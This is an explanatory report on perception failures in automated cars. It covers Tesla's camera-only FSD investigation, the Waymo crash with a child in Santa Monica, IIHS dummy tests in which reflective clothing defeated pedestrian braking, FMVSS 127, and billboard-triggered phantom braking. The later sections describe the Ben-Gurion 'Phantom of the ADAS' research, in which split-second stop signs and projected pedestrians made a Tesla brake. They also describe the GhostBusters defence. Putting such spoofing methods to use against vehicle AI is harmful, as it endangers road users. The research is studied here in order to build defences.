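In a camera-only system, the cameras supply both the evidence of a hazard and the evidence that the view is poor, so one fault can remove both. Radar could detect an object where the cameras showed nothing, although it also produces false readings. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency wants everything connected with it. In its letter, NHTSA says only that the document appears relevant to the limits of a vision-only system and to related design changes, so the title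 can't be taken as an admission that removing radar was a mistake.

Detection records may also be less informative for newer versions of FSD, because Tesla adopted an end-to-end model in 2024. In such a model, the planned path may not depend on the list of detected objects. NHTSA has asked which version each car was running.

### An update that might have mattered in three crashes

On 27 June 2024, Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. The next day, it started work on an update to the degradation detection system. According to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, Tesla's analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed in the cars.

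This is weak evidence that the update helps, because Tesla made the judgement itself and an effect on an incident could be anything from an earlier alert to a prevented crash. NHTSA doesn't say whether the update would have made no difference in the other six incidents or whether Tesla couldn't tell. When the agency upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concern also covers the updated system, which suggests it doesn't think the update solved the problem.

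Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the technique works against glare, it would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent its letter. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

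### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The fullest public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is preliminary and draws on video from the car and a school security camera.

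The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, ran forward, and crossed between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so by then she had crossed most of the car's width.

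NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes her running from behind a double-parked SUV, which differs slightly from the NTSB's account. The NTSB's account is probably more accurate on this point because it cites the video. NHTSA also mentions several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby.

Waymo says its system detected the child immediately, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports the company's claims that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, based on its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

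### Testing Waymo's comparison

The difference between 14 and 6 mph matters because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the car would have carried more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6. But outsiders can't check the comparison properly. The Robot Report notes that Waymo had not released a video of the crash, and peer review of the model doesn't establish that the company entered the right positions and timings for this case.

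Still, the claim is plausible. If the car and the model driver both start at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared, a contact speed of 14 mph means the model driver begins braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. Software may well be that much quicker than a person.

That calculation gives the human driver the same starting speed as the Waymo, which seems to be what Waymo means by the "same situation". If so, the comparison measures how quickly each responds once the child appears. It doesn't account for the possibility that an attentive driver would already have been going more slowly after seeing a school and a line of cars dropping off children.

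The Waymo might have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had been travelling slightly slower. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from about 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that began braking at the same point from 15.9 mph would have stopped just as it reached her, and one travelling at 15 mph would have stopped short. At 25 mph, the speed limit at that spot, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph. These figures are rough, since the reported speeds are approximate and brakes take a moment to build up force. A slower car would also have arrived later, perhaps after she had run clear.

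### Whether the school should have slowed the car

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026 to determine whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency accepts Waymo's report of minor injuries and doesn't dispute that the car braked for the girl. The dispute is about whether the car responded properly to warning signs before she appeared.

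The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB doesn't say how fast the Waymo was going inside the zone, so the published facts don't show whether it broke the 15-mph limit. NHTSA says it will examine compliance with posted limits. The car was 8 mph under the limit where the crash happened, but the queue of cars extended past the end of the zone, and so did the danger from children getting out of them.

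NHTSA's question risks judging the car in hindsight, since almost any collision with a pedestrian would have been milder if the car had been going more slowly. A car that crawled past every queue in the city would also be a nuisance. Many human drivers would probably have passed the school at closer to 25 mph, and Waymo's car compares well with them. But this queue was outside a school at drop-off time, and driving a 100-metre block at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds. It seems reasonable to expect a competent driver to slow down that much, though people could disagree about the exact speed.

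The Waymo may already have been making some allowance for the school, but its speed at one moment can't show whether it was. A car could be traveling at 17 mph because it had detected the children and settled at that speed, or because it was accelerating out of a turn toward 25 mph without adjusting for the school at all.

Waymo could probably tell from its records whether the crossing guard, the other children and the queue affected the car's planned speed. If the planned speed was 25 mph when the girl appeared, they had little effect. If it was 17 mph, Waymo could replay the scene in simulation, removing each in turn to see which changed the planned speed. Several may have the same effect, so it would also need a run with all of them removed. A planner might instead slow down only because its map marks a school zone, in which case it would speed up at the end of the zone however many children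 were nearby.

NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, whether by location or from signs, and how they classify children and groups of children. It also asked for synchronised views of the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users, and for a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows these questions but leaves the answers blank.

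As of 7 September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA had not published a finding from its evaluation. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November the agency was also looking into whether Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after a 2025 software recall.

### What companies must disclose

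Waymo and Tesla both reported their crashes to NHTSA under its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica crash the same day, and did so voluntarily, according to the company's account in The Robot Report. It filed the required report five days later. Tesla reported the Rimrock death seven months after the crash, but the dates alone don't show when Tesla learned of it.

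These reports are useful for finding crashes, but they contain little about why a car acted as it did. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises a report Waymo filed about a crash in Los Angeles in July 2026. The summary covers the sequence of events, the injuries, and the fact that the automated system was engaged, but not what the car's software detected or when.

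Companies may also withhold parts of a report. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that two people died in separate US crashes in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary. A car might stop in a lane because of a false alarm, a mechanical fault or something the driver did. Without the redacted passages, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell which explanation the company gave.

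Companies can also keep material in the investigation files from the public. A company that claims confidentiality gives NHTSA a complete version and a redacted one for the public, along with its reasons. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the agency's page for the FSD case were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. If a company fails to answer NHTSA fully, the agency can seek fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

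### Crashes that Tesla's data may not reveal

NHTSA's access to company records doesn't help where those records are incomplete. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period under investigation. The nine crashes are therefore a minimum, and dividing them by the number of cars or miles would not give a reliable crash rate.

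Poor labels can also hide the failure that NHTSA is investigating. Suppose that FSD cars had 100 crashes in glare, and the degradation detection system noticed the glare in 40 of them. An analyst who searched the records for the system's "degraded" flag would find only those 40 and conclude that the system had worked every time. The search would miss the other 60 because the system never flagged them. To avoid this problem, NHTSA's July letter requires Tesla to include crashes in which the car detected poor visibility, a later review found it, or a customer alleged it.

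For each crash, the agency wants the car's internal data logs, the video with and without the software's annotations, and a reconstruction of the planned path with the relevant road users marked. It also wants the number of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the crash. An investigator could use those records to build a timeline like the one for Tempe and check whether FSD lost track of the hazard before or after the camera image deteriorated. Testing whether glare caused the loss would still require running the same software on the scene with the glare removed.

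## Braking tests with pedestrian dummies, at night and in reflective clothing

Crash investigators have only one encounter to study, but engineers on a test track can repeat an encounter with a pedestrian dummy many times, changing one thing between runs, such as the street lighting or the dummy's jacket. Most of these tests use ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. The engineers measure what the car does, but they usually can't see what its software detected.

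### How a dummy test works

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes crossing tests at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. A car approaches a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized dummy crosses, from the near side of the road in some runs and the far side in others. The crossing is timed so that a car that doesn't brake will hit the dummy a quarter of the way across the car's width. Testing organisations use dummies that meet a specification intended to make them look like people to several kinds of sensor.

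A near-side crossing leaves the car little time. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and would hit the dummy a quarter of the way across its front, the dummy walks only 45 centimetres in front of the car before impact, which takes a third of a second at 1.4 metres a second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 10.3 metres to stop, so it has to start about 0.9 seconds before it would reach the dummy. The dummy is then about 85 centimetres outside the car's path, so a car that brakes only once the dummy is in front of it will hit the dummy.

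Kidd and Spivey score each run by the share of its speed the car loses before impact. A score of 100% means the car stopped in time, and anything less means it hit the dummy. IIHS also publishes ratings for car buyers, in which a car can earn a basic, advanced or superior grade.

Darkness has been a known weakness of these systems for years. For IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, researchers drove eight small SUVs from model years 2019 to 2022 at dummies in full darkness, first with high beams and then with low beams. Kidd and Spivey cite 2022 research that found pedestrian braking cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. In IIHS tests published in 2024, cars braked later and slowed less at night with low beams than in daylight or with high beams.

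### Three cars and four outfits

If poor light is the problem, brighter clothing ought to help. Kidd and Spivey tested this with a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from model year 2023. All three detect pedestrians with cameras, and two of them also use radar. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a retroreflective running jacket
- black clothing with retroreflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints
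- white clothing

Retroreflective material sends light back toward its source, so it looks very bright to a driver sitting just above the headlights. Strips on the joints also show how the limbs are moving, and people readily recognise that movement as walking.

The researchers lit the crosswalk to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux; the Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. They tested every combination of outfit, lighting and crossing direction with low beams and added high-beam runs for the dummy in black on the unlit road. They ran each combination up to three times, stopping early if the car clearly failed or succeeded.

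The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53 (2%). Together, the three cars hit it in 59% of 167 runs. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams for the Honda and the Mazda, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Jacket | Strips | White |
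|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the dummy in reflective strips, even at 20 lux, where both had slowed for the same dummy in plain black. The Honda never slowed for the dummy in the jacket either, but on the unlit road the Mazda slowed considerably more for the jacket than for black clothing.

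Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For instance, the Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, which is hard to explain, but those two averages come from six runs each at most. Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests. A light touch and a full-speed impact also count equally in the share of hits. A car that loses 95% of its speed from 25 mph touches the dummy at little more than 1 mph.

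The Subaru's one failure to stop was probably worse than IIHS reports. It happened in a run with the strips at 10 lux, and IIHS says the car still slowed by more than 80%. But Kidd and Spivey say the car stopped completely in the other 52 runs and its speed reduction averaged 98% across all runs. If it had slowed by 82% in the failed run, that average would be above 99%. The published averages are consistent if 82% is the mean of five runs with the strips at 10 lux, four of them complete stops. In that case, the Subaru lost only about 10% of its speed in the remaining run and hit the dummy at roughly 22 mph.

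IIHS had rated the Honda "advanced" and the Subaru "superior" in its own night-time tests, which use dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. A buyer could not tell from the Honda's grade that a reflective jacket could stop the car from responding.

### Why the strips might have hidden the dummy

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the bright strips on dark clothing as a segmented shape rather than a whole person. On a dark road, a camera would record a few short bright bars with gaps between them, and a network trained mostly on whole bodies might score that pattern as unlikely to be a person.

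The results show that the reflective strips affected braking. Adding them to black clothing, with nothing else changed, was an intervention that cut the Mazda's average slowdown at 20 lux from 84% to zero. Darkness alone can't explain this, because extra street lighting helped the Mazda respond to the dummy in black but not to the dummy in strips. The Honda's result on the unlit road is weaker evidence, because with low beams the car didn't respond to the dummy in black either.

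The test could not show how the strips had this effect. The researchers recorded the car's speed, acceleration and position, and filmed the road and the instrument panel, but they had no record of the detector's output. The segmented-form explanation fits the strips better than it fits the Honda's failure with the jacket, which covers the whole upper body. Perhaps the dark legs disappeared beneath the bright torso, leaving only half a person visible. The reflective material may also have been so bright that it spoiled the camera's exposure, or the software may have misclassified it as a road sign or a barrier, which often carry similar material.

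Further track tests could separate these possibilities. Strips of matte white cloth would visually break up the body in the same way, but without the headlight glare. If the car still didn't brake for the dummy, overexposure would be an unlikely cause. Covering the strips one at a time would show whether a particular strip was responsible. The detector's log would show whether the software had missed the dummy entirely or mislabeled it.

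The reason the Subaru performed so much better is equally uncertain. Its system compares the views from two cameras to measure distance, which may let it detect an upright object in the road without first recognising a human shape. But the three cars also differ in software and headlights, so a comparison of just three models can't isolate the cause.

### Newer tests, with real safety clothing

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether a fluorescent background would restore the human outline. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* describes a later, relevant test in which AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove four cars at 25 mph toward a robotic adult pedestrian. The pedestrian wore either ordinary clothes or the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews use.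 At night, the effect of the high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

The problem therefore extends beyond reflective strips on black clothing and beyond IIHS's test track. But the results are too mixed to support a simple rule that reflective clothing blinds these systems. It helps some cars detect pedestrians but makes others miss them, and a pedestrian can't tell which kind is coming. Pedestrians should still wear it, because it makes them easier for drivers to see and most of these systems are only a backup to the driver.

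AAA also found that cars avoided the pedestrian in 60% of night-time tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. That is a large improvement, but the sample was only four cars.

### Children and adults

The clothing study used only an adult dummy. Researchers have compared how well software detects different groups of people mainly by running detectors on street photographs. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study from before 2025, Xinyue Li and colleagues labelled the people in 8,311 images and ran eight research detectors on them. The proportion of children the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults.

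Detectors probably miss children more often than adults partly because children are smaller. A 1.2-metre child 27 metres away takes up as much of the image's height as a 1.8-metre adult 40 metres away. If a detector needs a figure to be that tall in the image, it will find the child 13 metres later, which leaves a car travelling at 40 km/h 1.2 seconds less to brake. But children in street photographs may also be partly hidden behind adults or parked cars more often, and comparing children with adults in a set of photographs doesn't fully separate these causes. A track test could separate them by sending a child dummy and an adult dummy across the same spot in the same clothes.

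A study of photographs also can't show how often a car would fail to brake. A detector that misses a child in one frame may detect her in the next, and the detectors in that study were not the software used in any particular production car.

### The American rule

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which will require automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on new passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph. In track tests, any contact with the dummy counts as a failure.

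*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists the pedestrian scenarios. An adult or child dummy crosses from the left or right, stands in the car's path, or walks along it. In one crossing scenario, which NHTSA corrected in November 2024, an obstruction hides the dummy at first, much as the queue of cars hid the girl in Santa Monica. None of the scenarios includes a dummy in reflective clothing, so a manufacturer could fix a car's response to the standard dummy in the dark without fixing a failure like the Mazda's.

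The standard also has two tests for false activation. In the first, the car drives over a steel trench plate, the kind that road crews lay over a hole. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a radar-based system might misclassify the plate as a stopped vehicle. In the second, the car passes between two vehicles that stand outside its path. The car approaches at 80 km/h in both tests. The standard allows mild unnecessary braking, but the car fails if it automatically adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared).

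These tests cover only a small part of the problem. Neither includes a person waiting safely on the pavement or a picture of one, either of which can also make a car brake. Land Line reports that truck drivers have complained of their trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. This standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, which use different systems, but a car's cameras and radar encounter the same objects.

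A short test is also a poor way to measure a rare error. The hypothetical detector described earlier, with one random false alarm every 2.8 hours, would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of raising one in a five-second test run. It would almost certainly pass, even though a large fleet of cars using it would raise false alarms many times an hour.

Because the tests penalise misses much more reliably than false alarms, manufacturers have a reason to make their systems more sensitive. In January 2025 the industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to block the standard. The group argues that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake erratically and frustrate their drivers, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report on Boursorama. It objects in particular to the requirement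 that a car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

The compliance date for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and moving the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. However, the agency's press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and some news reports treated the new date as settled. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. NHTSA's separate safety ratings for car buyers were due to cover pedestrian braking from model year 2026, but the agency postponed this by one model year (Federal Register, 2025).

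NHTSA says the technology hasn't progressed as much as it expected, citing preliminary tests in which model-year-2025 cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the delay unnecessary. The Subaru's results give the group some support, since the 2023 family car stopped for almost every dummy in the dark, but it was tested at 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car needs more than three times the distance to stop, so it has to detect the pedestrian much farther away, where low beams give less light.

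### What the car recognised when it stopped

These tests use dummies built to a detailed specification, which makes results comparable between cars but also means that the same figure appears in test after test. Kidd and Spivey worry that the specification may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for the dummies. A network could learn to respond to the outline of a dark shirt above blue trousers, or to the regular swing of the dummy's legs, and do well on the track without handling the variety of people on a real street.

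The Subaru stopped for the dummy in black clothing, white clothing and a reflective jacket at all three light levels. This is better evidence that it braked for the right reason than a stop for one outfit would be, because its braking in those runs can't have depended on one colour or a narrow range of brightness. It could still have been responding to any upright object moving toward its lane.

Engineers could check this by sending a plain box of the dummy's height across the road at the same speed. If the car also stopped for the box, it wouldn't need a human shape to brake. The stop would be correct, since a competent driver would brake for the box too, but the car might still predict the wrong path for a pedestrian who pauses or turns back. If the car drove into the box, some feature of the dummy must have mattered, and engineers could look for it by changing the head, legs and clothing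 one at a time.

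## Billboards and projected images that made cars brake

A car should brake for a dummy on a test track but drive past a person printed on a billboard, though both are imitations of people. Pictures of stop signs and vehicles pose the same problem, and owners have reported cars braking for both.

### The stop sign on a school-bus billboard

In April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman wrote on Twitter that his Model 3 "kept slamming on the brakes" on a stretch of road with no stop sign. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. After a few drives he noticed a billboard that showed a police officer and a large stop sign, reminding drivers to stop for school buses. He then filmed the car slowing from 35 mph to a stop in the middle of the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. Neither Futurism nor Jalopnik's *This Billboard That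 Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* reports a reply from Tesla.

A random false alarm would be very unlikely to recur at the same spot on several drives, so something about the place was probably responsible. The car also came to a complete stop, as a stop sign requires. But the road markings, the shape of the road, and anything the car had stored about that location were also the same on every drive. If a map wrongly marked a stop there, the car would have braked with or without the billboard.

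Weedman could have tested his explanation by driving the same stretch several times with the picture of the sign covered and several times with it uncovered. He could also have waited for the advertisement to change, though a software update before then would have spoiled the comparison. The billboard is still by far the most likely cause.

### A pictured van and a real collision

In May 2024, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto acknowledged that a picture had caused one of its cars to brake on a motorway. The car, an L9 SUV, was travelling at just under 50 mph on the G70 Expressway in Hubei province when it slowed sharply near a billboard advertising vans, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The owner blamed the driver-assistance system on social media. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* quotes a company representative who confirmed that the system had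 mistaken an image in an advertisement for a real vehicle. Li Auto said it would improve the software.

The accounts differ on some details. Wu (2024), in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*, describes a picture of a truck on a roadside billboard, while The Autopian describes vans on a billboard that the car passed under. A billboard above the road would put the pictured vehicles straight ahead in the camera image, roughly where real traffic would be. The Autopian attributes the braking to automatic emergency braking, whereas Wu refers more loosely to the "intelligent driving system".

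Li Auto's admission is better evidence than Weedman's inference, because the company had access to the car's records and little obvious reason to blame its own software. The traffic police had already held the owner fully responsible for the crash. He was asking for 20,000 yuan (about $2,750), and Carscoops' *Chinese SUV Duped By Billboard Brakes For Fake Crash, Causes Real Accident* reports that the company had offered 4,000 yuan.

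But Li Auto announced its conclusion without publishing the car's log. If the log recorded a truck at the billboard's position just before the car braked, and the software's rules required it to brake in response, the explanation would be about as well supported as the one for the Tempe crash. If Li Auto's engineers mainly watched the video and noticed a billboard, they made the same inference as Weedman.

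The Autopian presents the crash as happening despite lidar, though it notes that cheaper versions of the L9 don't have lidar. Wu identifies the car as an L9 Pro, which appears to be one of those cheaper versions. The crash is therefore poor evidence that lidar doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

### The Tesla phantom-braking complaints

Most drivers who report phantom braking can't identify a billboard as the cause. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It had received 354 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). In a letter to Tesla dated 4 May 2022, NHTSA reported 758. The inquiry covered braking under adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not automatic emergency braking, a separate function in these cars.

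NHTSA closed the evaluation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. Most of the reports came from Tesla's own records. The document also gives a count of 3,547 individual cars. If that count covers all the reports, about one car in 200 was involved, with an average of seven reports each.

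In a typical complaint, a car travelling at highway speed with nothing in the lane ahead lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, more than the 2.5 at which a car fails the federal false-activation tests. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop.

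NHTSA found no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low. A rough calculation supports this for well-spaced traffic. If the car in front loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds, a following driver who doesn't react during that time closes the gap by 6.7 metres. At 70 mph, a two-second gap is about 63 metres. A driver following at 10 metres would have 3.3 metres left and would still be going 15 mph faster than the car in front. The Li Auto crash shows that needless braking can end in a collision.

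Complaints had also become rare, with 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency adds that closing the case does not mean it found the cars free of safety defects, and that it may act again if circumstances change.

The inquiry did not establish what the cars were braking for. Many complaints mention sunny weather and shadows on the road, and a network could plausibly misclassify a dark shape across the lane as an obstacle. But drivers complain only when the car brakes, so the complaints can't show whether braking was more common in shadow than elsewhere. An investigator would also need to know how often cars drove without braking, both in shadow and elsewhere, or would need to test a car on the same road at the same speed with and without the shadow.

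Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which is NHTSA's best clue. This would make sense if radar had been helping the software reject false obstacles. In February and March 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at unexpected slowing, and complaints later declined. But the agency also found that complaints tended to arrive around news coverage, a recall and the opening of the inquiry. Some of the decline may reflect fading publicity or owners getting used to the problem.

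### Images shown for less than half a second

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel set out to cause such reactions. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed pictures to two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). They tested the Tesla Model X, with two generations of Autopilot hardware, and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver but doesn't operate the brakes. They call a picture with no depth a phantom if the system treats it as a real object.

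In one experiment, researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove a Tesla toward it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The dashboard displayed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph. WIRED's article *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* says the researchers made a Tesla stop for a projected pedestrian, so the car may have slowed further in other runs. The projections worked only at night, when they were bright enough to see.

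The team next measured how long a picture had to be visible by showing the Tesla a stop sign on a white screen for periods from one video frame, about 0.04 seconds, to one second. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 0.416 seconds. WIRED reports a threshold of 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye unit. The researchers' project page gives the same figure for the Tesla, which may be the shortest display that ever worked or the Mobileye figure attributed to the wrong system. The 0.416-second figure is safer to cite for the Tesla because it comes with a detection rate of 100%.

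If the software required several detections in a row before reacting, that would explain both the delay of four-tenths of a second and why very brief pictures often failed. Processing time could also account for part of the delay. At 50 km/h, a car covers 5.8 metres during the delay.

In the billboard experiment, the researchers placed a 42-inch television screen in the middle of a closed campus road to simulate a digital billboard. It played an ordinary advertisement with a stop sign inserted for half a second. The Tesla, now with the newer hardware, identified the stop sign and stopped suddenly. The Mobileye unit also gave false notifications in response to signs on a screen. The team used road signs for the billboard test and showed people only as projections on the road.

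Both companies disputed the importance of the results. Mobileye told the researchers that its system had no flaw and had correctly recognised an image of a street sign. After the first round of tests, Tesla declined to comment on a car in which somebody had manually enabled an experimental stop-sign feature. The manual change is a fair reason for caution about the stop-sign results, but it doesn't explain the braking for a projected person. Before the billboard paper appeared, Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was meant only for attentive drivers who were ready to take over.

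A driver wants to know the speed limit on the road, and a sign projected onto a tree doesn't set one. Mobileye's reply would be reasonable only if the device's sole job were to find pictures of signs.

### Why these tests are stronger evidence about the cue

Weedman looked around for a cause after a car had braked, whereas the Ben-Gurion team chose a suspected cause in advance and controlled when it appeared. In the timing experiment, the team varied how long the sign was on the screen while the car, the screen and the surroundings stayed the same. Detections depended on how long the sign was shown, which a shadow or a map error could not have caused.

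When the car slowed for the projection, its dashboard also displayed a pedestrian, which connects the picture to the detector's output as well as to the braking. The engineers who tested reflective clothing had no such record. The display doesn't prove that the car braked because it detected a pedestrian, since the software may use information that the dashboard doesn't show. But it would be an odd coincidence if the picture, the displayed pedestrian and the braking were unrelated.

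Projecting a pedestrian adds a patch of bright light as well as a human shape, so the car could in principle have braked for the light. Projecting a plain patch of the same size and brightness would settle this. The billboard test has a similar weakness, because the screen was itself an obstacle in the road. Playing the original advertisement without the stop sign would show whether the screen or the moving picture was enough to make the car brake. The displayed pedestrian and stop sign make these other explanations unlikely, but control runs would test them directly.

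These were also demonstrations on a few devices. They show that a picture could make a particular Tesla brake, but we can't infer from them how often pictures cause braking on ordinary roads, where advertisers aren't trying to reproduce a usable stop sign.

The pictures worked because of how developers train object detectors. A developer adjusts a network until it reliably finds the real people, vehicles and signs marked in many photographs, and the network learns the outlines, edges and colours that go with each label. A good photograph of a pedestrian has all of these, and if the training set contains no pictures marked "not a real person", nothing teaches the network to reject one. The Ben-Gurion team found that a leading research detector classified people in advertisements as pedestrians.

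### Whether another sensor would have helped

The Tesla in the first tests had forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which should have detected a solid person where the projection was. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had a "better safe than sorry" policy, so the car acted on what the camera detected even when the other sensors didn't confirm it. This is only a guess about Tesla's software, but it fits the results.

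Charlie Miller, who then ran autonomous-vehicle security at Cruise, told WIRED that these tricks wouldn't have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because lidar measures distance regardless of what a billboard shows. The researchers hadn't tested any such car, and Miller was defending his own industry's design, but his argument is sound for images of people and vehicles. Lidar would measure a flat panel or an empty stretch of road where the camera detected a person or vehicle.

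His argument is weaker for road signs, because a real stop sign is also a flat panel beside the road and a car needs a camera to read it. Lidar can measure the panel's size and position, which should distinguish a billboard 10 metres wide from a real sign. It helps less with a small screen at about the height of a sign.

Ben Nassi replied to Miller that a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents. Radar may return only a faint signal from a pedestrian, and lidar may have few points on a distant one. If the car requires every sensor to agree, it misses the pedestrian whenever any one sensor does. Requiring more sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, just as raising a detector's threshold does. Miller responded that developers of lidar-equipped cars had already solved the problem.

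### Judging whether an object is real

The researchers proposed a remedy that uses only the camera. When the detector finds a road sign, several small networks check whether it looks real. The team named the system GhostBusters. The published version has four networks, each of which receives a different part of the evidence:

- The surface network examines the sign itself in colour. A sign with the texture of bricks or leaves is probably a projection.
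- The light network examines brightness. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- The context network examines the surroundings with the sign blanked out. A pole at a junction is a sensible place for a sign, and the middle of the road isn't.
- The depth network examines how the image shifts between frames as the car moves. Nearby things shift more than distant ones, whereas everything in a flat picture shifts together.

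A final network combines the other networks' outputs and decides whether the sign is real. Separating the evidence is meant to stop the system from relying entirely on the easiest clue, which for projections would be brightness. The researchers trained the networks on video from night drives through a city and video of signs they had projected onto nine kinds of surface.

An earlier version, without the depth network, reportedly caught 97.6% of phantoms and mislabelled 2% of real objects. In the published paper, Nassi and colleagues report that the four networks together caught 99.4% of phantoms without dismissing any real sign in the test. The paper also gives a figure of 97.6%, but for a single ordinary network that the team trained for comparison, which also dismissed no real signs.

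### What the filter would cost

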